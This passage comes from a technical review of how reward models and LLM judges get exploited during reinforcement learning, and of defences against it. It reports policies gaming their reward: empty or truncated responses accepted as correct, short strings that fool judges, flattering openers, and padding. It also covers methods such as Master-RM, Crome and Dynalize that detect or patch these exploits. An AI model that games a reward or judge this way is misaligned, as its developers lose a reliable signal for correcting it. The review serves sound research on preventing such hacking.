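| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 11.8 → 3.9 | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 4.9 → 5.5 | 21.9 → 16.6 |

Training on paraphrases also helped against the other transformations, cutting the loss of accuracy by about half on both chat parts. Some of that improvement, however, arose because the new model was less accurate on the original text. On difficult chat, the overall drop shrank by about 8 points, and more than half of that came from lower accuracy on the original text. Accuracy on the transformed text is therefore a better measure of transfer. It rose by 3 to 4 points in three of the four parts, but on safety questions the model was less accurate on both the original and the transformed text.

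On difficult chat, the drop on the other transformations halved but the drop on paraphrases hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come mainly from learning to handle paraphrases. Perhaps the penalty made the reward model's scores less sensitive to surface form in general. How training used the paraphrases also mattered. When Wu and colleagues added the same paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the original ratings, the drops on the other transformations were 12.7, 13.3, 7.4 and 19.3 points, smaller than with standard training but larger than with the explicit penalty.

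The benefit carried over to a mild form of optimisation, in which a language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked one. A judge preferred the paraphrase-trained model's picks to the standard model's in up to 59% of cases. But people designed all 28 transformations without searching for a particular reward model's weak points, and Wu and colleagues expect targeted changes to do more damage. The benchmark is now a common test for other training methods, including the one by Srivastava and colleagues.

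### A judge trained on opening sentences

Deliberately searching for exploits is a harder test, and researchers have done this with judges that check answers. A judge's false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts.

The judge in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* had rewarded a policy for writing openers with no reasoning after them. To fix this, the researchers sampled 20,000 of the 160,000 training examples of an earlier judge, Multi-sub RM. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution for each, and the researchers kept only the first sentence, which usually announces a method and contains no answer. They labelled these sentences as incorrect and added them to the original data. The added examples cover a single perturbation family, truncation after the first sentence. The resulting judges are called Master-RM, and the smaller one has 7 billion parameters and the same base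 model as Multi-sub RM.

The test replaced the whole response with one of ten strings. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were short phrases that announce a solution, in four languages. The researchers checked that none of the ten appeared among the 20,000 sentences, so the test measures protection against unlisted variants. Across five datasets, the smaller Master-RM accepted the strings 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. GPT-4o averaged 14.6% and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters 80.6%. The added sentences did not visibly harm ordinary judging, since agreement with human verdicts was 0.90 for Master-RM and 0.91 for Multi-sub RM, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

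Master-RM and Multi-sub RM differ mainly in the 20,000 sentences added to Master-RM's training data, so comparing them shows what those sentences contributed. Multi-sub RM already averaged only 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for their common base model, so ordinary training on answer checking had removed most of the weakness without any added corruptions. On the three mathematics datasets, Multi-sub RM averaged 0.1% or less, which left almost nothing to fix. The added sentences helped mainly on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. Although every added example was a sentence, the protection extended to a single blank space, which Multi-sub RM accepted on 11.5% of those questions and Master-RM on 0.1%.

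### New strings against the same judge

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested the same judges with strings that an automated search had found on six general-purpose models. The strings are short, and a policy could plausibly write them during training. Each string again replaced the whole response. A question counted as a false positive if any string in the pool fooled the judge on it.

| Judge | Ten known strings, MATH | Pool of found strings, MATH | Ten known strings, GSM8K | Pool of found strings, GSM8K |
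|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM | 0.55% | 10.77% | 0.00% | 9.18% |
| Master-RM | 0.00% | 9.63% | 0.00% | 8.86% |
| Omni-Judge | 0.01% | 99.41% | 0.00% | 99.79% |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, training on the 20,000 opening sentences eliminated false positives on the ten known strings but reduced those on the new strings by only about a tenth. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, it reduced false positives on the new strings by about 3%. Master-RM's resistance to the new strings therefore comes almost entirely from the training it shares with Multi-sub RM.

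The size of the pool explains part of the jump from 0% to nearly 10%. In a related test, Li and colleagues used about 830 strings on Master-RM. If that many strings succeeded independently, each would need to fool the judge on only about one question in 8,000 to give a combined rate of 9.63%, and ten such strings would together reach about 0.1%. The same combined rate could also come from a single string, which would be far worse in training because a policy could learn one phrase that is rewarded on a tenth of all questions.

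Comparing equal numbers of known and found strings is fairer, and results for one general-purpose judge, Llama 3.3 70B, make this possible. On MATH, the ten known strings fooled it on 68.0% of questions, while the ten most widely effective found strings fooled it on 61.5% and the full pool of 936 on 99.85%. For this judge, the search found more exploits than people had listed, but its best ten were no stronger than the ten known ones.

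The 0.01% figure for Omni-Judge also needs caution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* gave the same judge the same ten strings on MATH and measured 23.4% on average and 49.4% for the worst string. The two tests probably differed in some detail, such as the prompt format, so Omni-Judge may not have been nearly immune to the known strings. Most of the found strings that worked on Omni-Judge were also formatting artefacts, which a developer could strip out before judging. When Li and colleagues discarded every string with special symbols, role labels or words such as "answer", its false positive rate on one pool fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. The same filter only lowered the rate from 98.3% to 94.5% for Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose judge, because ordinary words fooled it too.

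Replacing the whole response is an extreme test, since a policy usually writes something that resembles a solution. Li and colleagues therefore also appended the strings to wrong solutions. This fooled Omni-Judge on 58.1% of questions and Qwen3-30B on 23.0%. It fooled neither Master-RM nor Multi-sub RM on any of the 200 questions, so the sentences added to Master-RM's training data can't explain its resistance.

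However, these tests may understate how vulnerable Master-RM is, because the search ran on other models and only strings that transferred could succeed. A low rate can be misleading. The transferred strings fooled General-Verifier, a specialised judge that writes out its reasoning, on 0.00% of MATH questions, but ten strings that Li and colleagues wrote to suit its prompt format fooled it on 32%.

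### Turning the found strings into training data

Li and colleagues next used the strings they had found to train judges. They made 10,000 examples for each judge, half correct and half incorrect. The incorrect half included bare strings, realistic wrong answers, and strings inside plausible solutions. To test transfer, they trained each judge only on strings found on models from its own family and tested it on strings found on models from other families. For Omni-Judge, this gave 265 strings for training and 572 for testing.

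| Strings used to train Omni-Judge | False positives on its own family's strings | False positives on other families' strings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| All 265, sampled naively | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| The ten known strings | 0.5% | 15.0% |
| All 265, balanced over nine mechanisms | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Ten, with every mechanism represented | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| The ten that fooled the judge most widely | 1.3% | 98.2% |
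| Fifty, mostly from two mechanisms | 0.7% | 99.9% |

Naive sampling had the same result as training on one kind of image noise. False positives fell from 99% to zero on strings from the judge's own family but didn't fall at all on the other strings. Two of the selections made Omni-Judge much worse on unlisted strings than it was before training. The judge may have learned to reject a few specific patterns and accept whatever lacked them.

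The row for the ten known strings covers training directly on those strings. Master-RM was trained differently, on 20,000 opening sentences, with the ten strings kept out of its training data.

Balancing helped because the pool was lopsided. Li and colleagues sorted the strings into nine groups by surface features. Two groups supplied 230 of the 265 strings, while five had only two strings each. One of those five imitates part of the template that presents material to the judge. On the general-knowledge dataset, strings of this kind caused 99% of the failures that remained after naive training. They made up less than 1% of the naive pool but about a ninth of the balanced one. The list therefore included this kind of exploit, but the naively trained judge saw it too rarely to learn it. The image classifiers of Mintun and colleagues coped with much rarer examples, possibly because they trained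 for longer than the judge, which went through its data only once.

It is less clear how firmly these results support balancing. The results for each selection of ten or fifty strings come from a single training run, and false positive rates ranging from 4% to 99.9% suggest that another run might look quite different. The grouping also mattered. When Li and colleagues balanced the same pool over groups formed by a clustering algorithm, false positive rates on unlisted strings were 96% to 99%. Balancing made no difference for judges built on Qwen models because naive sampling already worked, reducing Qwen3-30B's false positive rate on other families' strings from 98.3% to 0.4%.

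A second search with a different random seed produced 3,954 strings that the first had not found. With these strings, the balanced version of Omni-Judge accepted a wrong response on 12.3% of questions and the naive version on 31.0%. For the trained Qwen3-30B, the rate rose from 0.4% to 10.3%. The larger pool probably accounts for some of that rise, since each extra string is another chance for the judge to err. The new strings are mostly variants, because the same search procedure produced them.

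Li and colleagues also searched for new strings that would exploit the trained judges, but none of the 50 candidates for Omni-Judge or the 807 for Qwen3-30B worked. The Omni-Judge result is weak evidence of protection, because a search on the untrained version had found only 35 genuine exploits, none of which worked on more than one question.

### What policies found in training

A policy in training has to find exploits itself, without strings supplied by researchers. Li and colleagues trained a policy with half a billion parameters on 500 MATH problems, using Qwen3-30B as the judge. They did ten runs with the ordinary judge and ten with a version trained on naively sampled strings. Each run produced 8,000 responses, and they called a run collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones.

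| | Ordinary judge, MATH | Trained judge, MATH | Ordinary judge, GSM8K | Trained judge, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mean wrong responses accepted | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median wrong responses accepted | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Correct responses | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The medians are more reliable because one GSM8K run contributed 5,629 of the wrong responses. The shares of correct responses are approximate because a response counted as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. Even so, the trained judge clearly prevented the collapses in this set-up.

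The most common exploit wasn't on the list. Of the 13,190 wrong responses that the ordinary judge accepted across both datasets, 11,594 were empty. The trained judge accepted only 74 empty responses in the same number of runs, although Li and colleagues had found its training strings without reference to empty responses. This is the clearest case in these experiments of training on a list protecting against an exploit outside it. However, in two of the ten MATH runs with the trained judge, the policy still degraded, with responses shrinking to fewer than 30 words on average, even though the judge rewarded few wrong ones.

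Exploits also occurred in other set-ups, all with judges that had not been trained on corruptions. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the ordinary Qwen3-30B judge accepted between 96 and 191 wrong responses per run, which is below the threshold for collapse. This stronger policy had less to gain from exploits because it solved more problems. With General-Verifier as the judge, all five runs collapsed, and about half of the responses were wrong but accepted. When a response stopped before giving an answer, General-Verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the response.

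The tests with found strings didn't predict this failure. General-Verifier had the lowest false positive rate of any judge in those tests, at 0.00% on MATH. The tests also didn't predict that a run with the untrained Omni-Judge would avoid collapse. Omni-Judge had one of the highest false positive rates among the specialised judges, at 99.41%, but the small policy never wrote the strings that fool it. For the same reason, the Omni-Judge runs couldn't show whether balanced training does better than naive training. The evidence for balancing comes only from the tests with fixed strings.

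### Variants and new kinds

Opening sentences, punctuation marks and empty responses all lack an answer, so a judge that has learned to look for one can reject them despite their surface differences. If we classify exploits by what makes the response wrong, these are variants of one kind, even where no rule on the list could have generated them. Protection against them is good evidence that training on a short list can teach a judge a general lesson when the lesson is this simple.

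Reward models for counselling or fiction have no simple rule to learn like the one in answer checking, because a padded reply and a one-word reply are bad for different reasons. Results from answer checking therefore probably overstate how well training on corrupted pairs protects an open-ended reward model. Wu and colleagues worked in a setting closer to open-ended replies, and they report gains of a few points of accuracy on changes that nobody had optimised against the model.

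There is less evidence about new mechanisms. General-Verifier's tendency to complete unfinished answers resembles none of the nine mechanisms, and these experiments did not test whether a judge trained on strings would resist it. A mechanism that made up less than 1% of the training strings exploited Omni-Judge successfully about as often as if training had not covered it, so one missing from training seems unlikely to do less damage unless it closely resembles a listed mechanism.

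A direct test would train the judge on eight of the nine mechanisms, leaving out each in turn, and measure both the false positive rate on the omitted mechanism and what a policy learns to write. Geirhos and colleagues did the first half of this test with image noise, and accuracy on the omitted type stayed close to chance even when training included a similar-looking type.

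## Can training data be built without listing exploits?

To get around incomplete lists of flaws, designers can describe what makes an answer good and make answers worse in those respects, or search for responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Both approaches make reward models more robust to changes that nobody put in the training data. But a description of good answers is also a list, of qualities instead of flaws, and a search needs some way to label the responses it finds. Most of the evidence also comes from tests in which the reward model ranks ready-made responses, which puts much less pressure on it than reinforcement learning does.

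### Swapping responses between prompts

An early method, *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), requires no list of flaws or virtues. It divides whatever makes annotators prefer a response into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. The first part includes whether an answer explains why pasta cooks slowly in the mountains, if that was the question. Features such as length, bold type and an opening like "Sure, here is the response:" belong to the second part, and the paper calls them artefacts. Ordinary preference data can't always separate the two parts, because both responses in a pair address the prompt.

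Their remedy is to shuffle the data. Each prompt keeps its own two responses and gets two from each of two other prompts, which makes six responses and 15 possible pairs. One of these is the original pair. Eight pair one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own is labelled the winner. The other six contain only borrowed responses and are labelled ties. A borrowed response is as likely to be long or bold as one of the prompt's own, so artefacts don't predict the winner in the added pairs, and nobody has to know what the artefacts are.

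Training on swapped responses raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues also planted an artefact in the training data by adding the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning responses. They then added the same opening to some newly sampled responses and had each reward model choose among the samples. The model trained on swapped responses chose those with the opening less often than the standard model did.

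However, the method treats anything that depends on the prompt as quality. That includes an unwanted paragraph on vapour pressure and a wrong boiling point, since both are on topic for the pasta question. Liu and colleagues claim that the added pairs remove any causal effect of artefacts on the label, but they prove this only within the added pairs. The human pairs stay in the training data, and the longer response wins in about 60% of them.

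### Naming what makes an answer good

Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, starts from a description of what makes an answer good. A language model called the oracle (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) reads a question and names five attributes that matter for answering it. For the pasta question, these might include accuracy, clarity and concision. The oracle then writes five versions of the better of the two human-rated answers, each worse on one attribute, and five versions of the other answer, each better on one attribute. Each version is paired with its original, and the better answer in the pair is labeled as preferred.

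A rewrite rarely changes only one thing. In a published example, the oracle improved the accuracy of an answer about global warming by adding explanations, which also made it longer. To stop the reward model from learning such side effects, Srivastava and colleagues take two answers to one question, attach them to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. One of their examples matches two summaries of a Renaissance comedy with a question about standards for serial cables. Neither summary answers it, so no difference between them should earn any reward. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores, a tie costs

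$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The cost is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

These steps expand the data to about 21 times its original size. A filter then keeps only the added pairs on which a standard reward model is wrong or unsure, which leaves about 3.5 times the original amount.

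### What the theory assumes

Crome relies on a causal model in which the question and a few causal attributes determine how good an answer is. Every other feature is spurious, meaning that it may accompany quality in the data but doesn't affect it. Spurious features can be unknown and far more numerous than causal ones. The model also assumes that the link between causal attributes and quality stays the same when the annotators or the source of the answers change.

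The 2025 version of the work by Srivastava and colleagues states a theorem under five idealised conditions:

- Every attribute is either present or absent.
- True quality is a quadratic function of the causal attributes, with few non-zero coefficients.
- The learned reward is also quadratic, but may include spurious attributes and their products with causal ones.
- Changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one.
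- Each rewrite flips exactly one causal attribute and leaves the others as they were.

Suppose there are $k$ causal attributes, $\ell$ spurious ones and $m$ rewritten examples. A regression that limits the total size of the coefficients then recovers the true ones with an error of roughly

$$\lVert\theta_{\text{rest}}\rVert_1\left(\frac{1}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

where $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains all but the largest coefficients. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside a logarithm. With five causal attributes, going from a thousand spurious ones to a million multiplies the second term by only about 1.4. If the conditions held, designers could ignore most of what might go wrong.

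The fourth condition conflicts with the paper's own account of rewriting, in which spurious features often change along with causal ones. The version published at ICLR 2026 reduces the theorem to a remark in the main text.

The theorem also describes a different kind of training, a regression that limits the size of its coefficients. Such a regression gives no weight to a feature that never varies within a pair. A reward model also learns from the human pairs, where length does vary and often predicts the winner. Features that both copies share, such as the word "galactic", still mostly cancel, as they do in padded pairs.

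### Results on fixed benchmarks

Srivastava and colleagues trained most of their models on about 60,000 human-rated pairs plus the added data. They tested one design that takes both responses together and picks the better one, and another that gives each response a score, as reward models for reinforcement learning usually do. The table shows percentage accuracy for models built on Gemma-2-9B.

| Test | Standard | Swapped responses (RRM) | Crome |
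|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, comparing design | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, scoring design | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| reWordBench, comparing design | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| reWordBench, scoring design | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| Better response at least 100 tokens shorter, comparing design | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |

The gains on reWordBench, a benchmark of altered text, are good evidence of transfer because Crome's training data deliberately excluded the benchmark's transformations. More data alone doesn't explain the improvement, since giving the RRM model 50% more examples left its accuracy almost unchanged. It is less clear that the result for short answers involves an unlisted flaw, because the oracle's attributes sometimes include concision, which effectively puts padding on the list for some questions.

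The average also hides some large losses. With the comparing design, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 transformations but did 31 points worse on one that appends the losing program to the winning one and vice versa. The appended code never runs, so the ranking shouldn't change. The scoring design didn't have this problem, but it lost 19 points on a transformation that adds the comment "# bad" to lines of code. One such weakness is enough for a policy to exploit during training, if the policy can reach it.

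Tie pairs contributed less than the theory suggests. Srivastava and colleagues write that every version with ties beat the version without them, but in their charts Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench was 9.2 points without ties and 8.1 with irrelevant-question ties. Those ties helped mainly on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, where Crome went from 7.0 points behind RRM to 0.7 ahead. Crome's lead on reWordBench was larger, at 12.5 points, with another kind of tie, in which the oracle rewrote the worse answer until its content matched that of the better one.

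### Letting the reward model guide the search

Pathmanathan and Huang use the reward model itself to find its weak points, whereas Crome's oracle doesn't target the weak points of a particular reward model. They look for bad responses that score above a good one and good responses that score below a bad one. A policy can exploit only the first kind of error.

To find a bad response with a high score, they first train a policy on the human pairs with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step, this policy proposes its $k$ most likely next tokens, and the search picks the one that maximises

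$$r(x, y_{<i}\,v) + \alpha \log \pi^{-}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, $v$ is a candidate token and $\pi^{-}$ is the policy trained on reversed labels. The first term raises the reward and the second, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the text fluent. The reward model was trained to score whole responses, so its score for a partial one is only a rough guide. To find good responses with low scores, the search uses a policy trained on the ordinary labels and looks for tokens that lower the reward.

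Pathmanathan and Huang search for variants of only 5% of the training pairs, choosing those that the reward model ranks most confidently. They pair each variant that the model misjudges with the original response of the opposite class, label the pair correctly and retrain. On one dataset, this increased the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790, whereas RRM used 340,296. The retrained model lost less accuracy on average under their four test perturbations, although it did slightly worse on capitalisation. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each, drops this small could be due to chance.

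The guided search found good responses with low scores, which random edits and prompts based on named attributes failed to find. But it was only about as effective as these simpler methods at finding bad responses with high scores, the kind of error that matters more here.

The labels limit what the search can find, because a response counts as good or bad according to which policy wrote it. If annotators tend to overrate padded answers, a policy trained on their labels will pad its answers, and the search will count those answers as good. The search can therefore expose errors the reward model made while learning from the annotators, but not the annotators' own errors. Both datasets also concern safety, so "bad" mostly means harmful, and a search for harmful text with a high score is unlikely to produce a one-word counselling reply. Adv-RM, a related method, trains a whole policy to attack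 the reward model, but it too needs a way to decide which high-scoring responses are bad. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that generating every possible failure may be intractable.

### Virtues as a list

Listing virtues has an advantage over listing flaws, since one virtue can rule out many flaws. If an oracle names "acknowledges what the person has shared" as an attribute of a good counselling reply, the reward model can learn to penalise "Night." even though nobody foresaw one-word replies. The oracle also writes a new list for each question. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced the oracle's attributes with five fixed surface features, such as emoji and length, the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench was significantly lower.

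But the oracle lists only five attributes per question, and only those it can identify as important. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes concerns such lists of things that people value. The human pairs carry some information about attributes that the oracle leaves out, though they didn't prevent exploits in ordinary reward models. Crome's accuracy on reWordBench also varied with the oracle, from 73.1% with Gemini to 67.9% with the smaller Gemma-3-27B. On RewardBench, Crome scored 87.9%, while Gemini scored 85.0% judging the same pairs directly. This suggests that Crome isn't simply copying its oracle, but it doesn't test whether the reward model can detect a virtue that the oracle never lists.

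Naming a virtue such as accuracy also doesn't cover every way an answer can lack it. If the oracle lowers the accuracy of the pasta answer by changing 93 °C to 83 °C, the result is the same pair that the inserted-error family produced. The reward model learns from the errors that Gemini writes on request, while a policy may find more convincing ones.

Some exploits are visible only across many responses. A single story containing the word "galactic" may be perfectly good, but the repetition is a fault when almost every story contains it. An oracle that reads one question at a time is unlikely to name variety across thousands of stories as an attribute.

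Irrelevant-question ties need no description of the flaw, but they may not fill these gaps. They cover only differences that already occur between the human-rated answers or that the oracle's rewriting happens to introduce. These may not include a habit that a policy develops later in training.

A reward model can also satisfy every such tie and still reward an exploit. Suppose it scores every irrelevant answer 0 and every relevant answer by its quality, plus half a point for bullet points. All the ties hold, but bullet points still add half a point to relevant answers, and a policy's answers are usually relevant. Srivastava and colleagues describe almost this outcome as the aim: bullet points should be rewarded "only if the content of the answer is relevant to ...". Whether a real reward model learns this conditional rule or stops rewarding bullet points altogether is an empirical question.

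### Selection and training

The three methods have been tested under different amounts of optimisation. Best-of-$N$ selection only picks among $N$ responses from a fixed policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes further by training the policy on pairs of responses that the reward model has labelled, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm for full reinforcement learning.

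| Method | Best-of-$N$ | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Up to 64 | One set of labelled responses | No |
| Crome | Up to 32 | Three rounds with new responses | No |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | 16 | One set of labelled responses | Yes, with early stopping |

Crome does well in best-of-$N$ selection. When each model picked from 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 45% of the time and the standard model's 22% of the time, and the rest were ties. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that large values of $N$ bring out rare spurious features, but 32 is small for this purpose. A flaw that appears in one response in a thousand would turn up among the 32 candidates for only about 3% of prompts. Picking the best of 32 also shifts the output distribution by at most about 2.5 nats of KL divergence, and it can't build up an exploit gradually as training can.

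Even this mild pressure exposed a weakness. The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which the selected response was harmful.

| Responses to choose from | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| 32 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 39.4 |

A reward model that picked at random would give the same percentage in every row. All three percentages rise, though more slowly for Crome, so each model tends to favour harmful responses over safe ones.

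The DPO results show that a reward model's performance on a fixed test can be a poor guide to the length of the answers a policy learns to write. Crome was far better than the standard model at recognising when a shorter answer was better. Yet after three rounds of DPO, the policy trained with Crome wrote answers only slightly shorter than those of the policy trained with the standard model, with an average length of 3,445 against 3,572. Its answers were still better by the usual measure, the length-adjusted win rate (59.9% against 52.4%), so the extra length may not have been just padding. Liu and colleagues had reported that RRM shortened DPO answers from 2,416 characters to 1,723. In the three-round runs of Srivastava and colleagues, the RRM policy instead wrote slightly longer answers than the standard one, at 3,774. The two experiments used different training data and different numbers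 of rounds, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

Only Pathmanathan and Huang trained a policy with reinforcement learning. Their PPO policy wrote somewhat less harmful answers than one trained against the original reward model, with similar readability and diversity. This shows their patch didn't spoil the reward model for training. The result is weak evidence about unanticipated exploits, because early stopping can end a run before overoptimisation becomes visible, and a habit such as opening most replies with "Okay" would barely affect measures of harmfulness or readability. A stronger test would be to train a policy well past the point where its gold score peaks and then read its outputs.

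## What happens when exploits seen in training runs become new training pairs?

In mining, developers train a policy, read what it wrote, and turn the exploits they find into new training pairs, so they don't have to guess every exploit in advance. In the most detailed test so far, a new policy also exploited the retrained reward model. It is less clear whether that policy found new exploits or repeated old ones, because most of the behaviours on the second list resemble something on the first.

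### From a training run to a patch

Mining with training pairs takes six steps:

1. Sample responses from a training run, along with their scores.
2. Look for features that the high-scoring responses share.
3. Decide whether each feature is a flaw or a real improvement.
4. Build pairs in which a response without the flaw beats one with it.
5. Retrain the reward model on the old pairs and the new ones.
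6. Train a policy again and read its output.

The first two steps limit what mining can find. In the runs of Baldo and colleagues, a language model called the proposer read 32 responses at a time, two from each of 16 prompts, and could report a behaviour only if it appeared under at least two prompts. If the proposer recognised every instance, a behaviour present in 10% of responses would qualify in 84% of readings, one present in 5% in 47%, and one present in 1% in only 4%. With about 40 readings in a run, even the rarest of these would probably qualify at least once, but a real proposer would miss some instances. Mining can also find an exploit only after it has appeared in the policy's output.

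The third step takes judgement because successful training, like reward hacking, makes some features more common and raises the score. *AMARIS* (2026), a system for improving written scoring criteria, uses a language model to make this decision. The model reads a response, estimates how likely the response is to be reward hacking, and chooses between a "Patch", which fixes an error in the criteria, and an "Upgrade", which raises the standard.

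Baldo and colleagues told their proposer to report only flaws that definitely make a reply worse and that a judge could check on a single reply. This instruction works poorly for the habit of opening with "Okay", which is harmless in a single reply. The proposer can catch such a habit only by describing it as a flaw in each reply. The instructions also give examples of what to look for, including length inflation, stacked questions, and formulaic openers and closers. These examples reintroduce the designers' expectations, because a model that has just read about padding is likely to find it.

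The policy usually writes the two responses in a mined pair separately, so they differ in many ways and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. In a corrupted pair, ideally only one change separates the responses. The advantage of mined pairs is that they contain flaws in the form a policy actually produces, which a designer's rule may not reproduce.

### Early against late responses

*InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which describes the training of a family of chat models, gives an early public account of mining. After each round of reinforcement learning, the team looked for exploits and built pairs that contrasted responses from early and late in that round. Comparing the two helps find exploits, because training has probably encouraged any habit that is rare early and common late. But such a habit may not be bad, since late responses should also be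 better in some respects. A pair that prefers the early response penalizes everything that distinguishes the late one, including any improvements.

Exploits seen in training runs became new training pairs in three rounds. Alongside these quick patches, professional annotators compared responses from various stages of training, a slower process meant to improve the reward model in general.

Cai and colleagues claim that 20 to 100 pairs are enough to largely close one exploit. That is a tiny amount of data for a reward model trained on up to 2.4 million pairs, since 100 pairs make up about one in 24,000. Their loss function may explain how so few could matter. If $P$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct ordering, a pair costs

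$$L = -\big(1 - 2\max(0,\, P - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)^2 \log P$$

A pair with $P = 0.1$, which the model ranks wrongly, has a loss of 2.30. A pair with $P = 0.9$ has a loss of 0.004, compared with 0.105 under the ordinary loss. One badly misranked pair therefore adds as much to the total as about 550 easy ones, up from 22 under the ordinary loss. Pairs that show a new exploit are likely to be misranked, so they would get most of this extra weight.

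But no published experiment supports the claim. Cai and colleagues report ablations, which change or remove one component to see what it contributed, for two other parts of their system. They tested how they initialised the critic, a network that estimates future reward during PPO, and the prompts that tell the reward model which kind of task it is scoring. They don't compare reward models with and without the patches, name the exploits they patched, or report whether any came back in the next round.

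The finished models' scores don't settle the matter either. Reinforcement learning raised the 20-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational answers, from 8.0% to 21.8%. But its accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow exact instructions such as including a required keyword, fell from 48.7% to 42.2%. Both changes reflect the whole training process, not just the patches. Cai and colleagues also released the checkpoints that did best on validation data, so these scores wouldn't show any overoptimisation that came later in a run.

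### A rubric written from early runs

Exploits found in training runs can also be used to write rubrics instead of training pairs. A rubric is a list of written criteria that a judge applies to each response, and some developers use one in place of a reward model. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a policy this way and saw it quickly exploit particular criteria. They collected responses with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks, and wrote a "defence rubric" for later stages of training.

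The published version checks each response for praise of the user's question in the first sentence and for praise of the response itself, such as a closing note that calls it well structured. A response with either receives a score of zero, whatever its other merits.

The rule is narrow. Under its instructions, "This is a great question" counts as praise, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" is exempt because it compliments the topic, not the question. A policy could therefore keep its flattering opener by praising the topic instead, which would be a clear example of what Arbital calls the nearest unblocked strategy. Huang and colleagues don't report whether this happened. They credit the defence rubric with longer and more stable training, but give no figures and no comparison with a run that lacked it.

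Other style flaws evidently got through. One of their style rubrics asks for short, plain sentences and emotional restraint, but the sample response published with it includes the line "My body was a symphony of ache".

*CARE* (2026), a method for updating rubrics during training, separates two causes of such failures: a criterion with a loophole, which developers should rewrite, and a missing criterion, which they should add. A better judge can't make up for a missing criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges preferred the trained policy to its starting model when they applied the rubric, but preferred the starting model when they compared overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised verbosity, factual drift and irrelevance.

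### Penalties that change during a run

Baldo and colleagues mine exploits while the policy is still training. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties from its score:

$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list of penalties active at training step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if a judge finds behaviour $j$ in the response and 0 if it doesn't. Every five steps, the proposer reads 32 responses, each marked as above or below the average for its prompt, and describes flaws that the reward model seems to reward. A second check discards any flaw that an active penalty already covers. Each cycle adds at most one penalty, and a penalty is removed from the list after a step in which no sampled response triggers it.

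They tried this on two tasks. In counselling, the policy wrote the next reply in one of 10,000 private conversations, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In fiction, the policy wrote stories for 12,414 public prompts, and the reward model was trained on readers' preferences. The next table compares training with and without penalties. MindEval, the counselling benchmark, is scored from 1 to 6, and the fiction benchmark from 0 to 100.

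| Training run | Benchmark, best checkpoint | Benchmark, average late in training | Benchmark, step 200 | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Fiction, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Fiction, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

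With penalties, both policies reached a higher peak and declined much less afterwards. Their reward model scores were also lower, as one would expect if part of the score had come from exploits. The small remaining declines could be noise, since the best of many noisy checkpoints will usually look better than the last one.

The same language model, GLM 5.2, proposed the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which might have favoured the penalised runs. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Late in training, the penalised runs led by 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2. This makes it much less likely that the lead came from a bias specific to GLM 5.2. But no people rated the conversations, and the MindEval judge's prompt included guidelines on length, so the benchmark may have favoured runs with penalties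 against padding.
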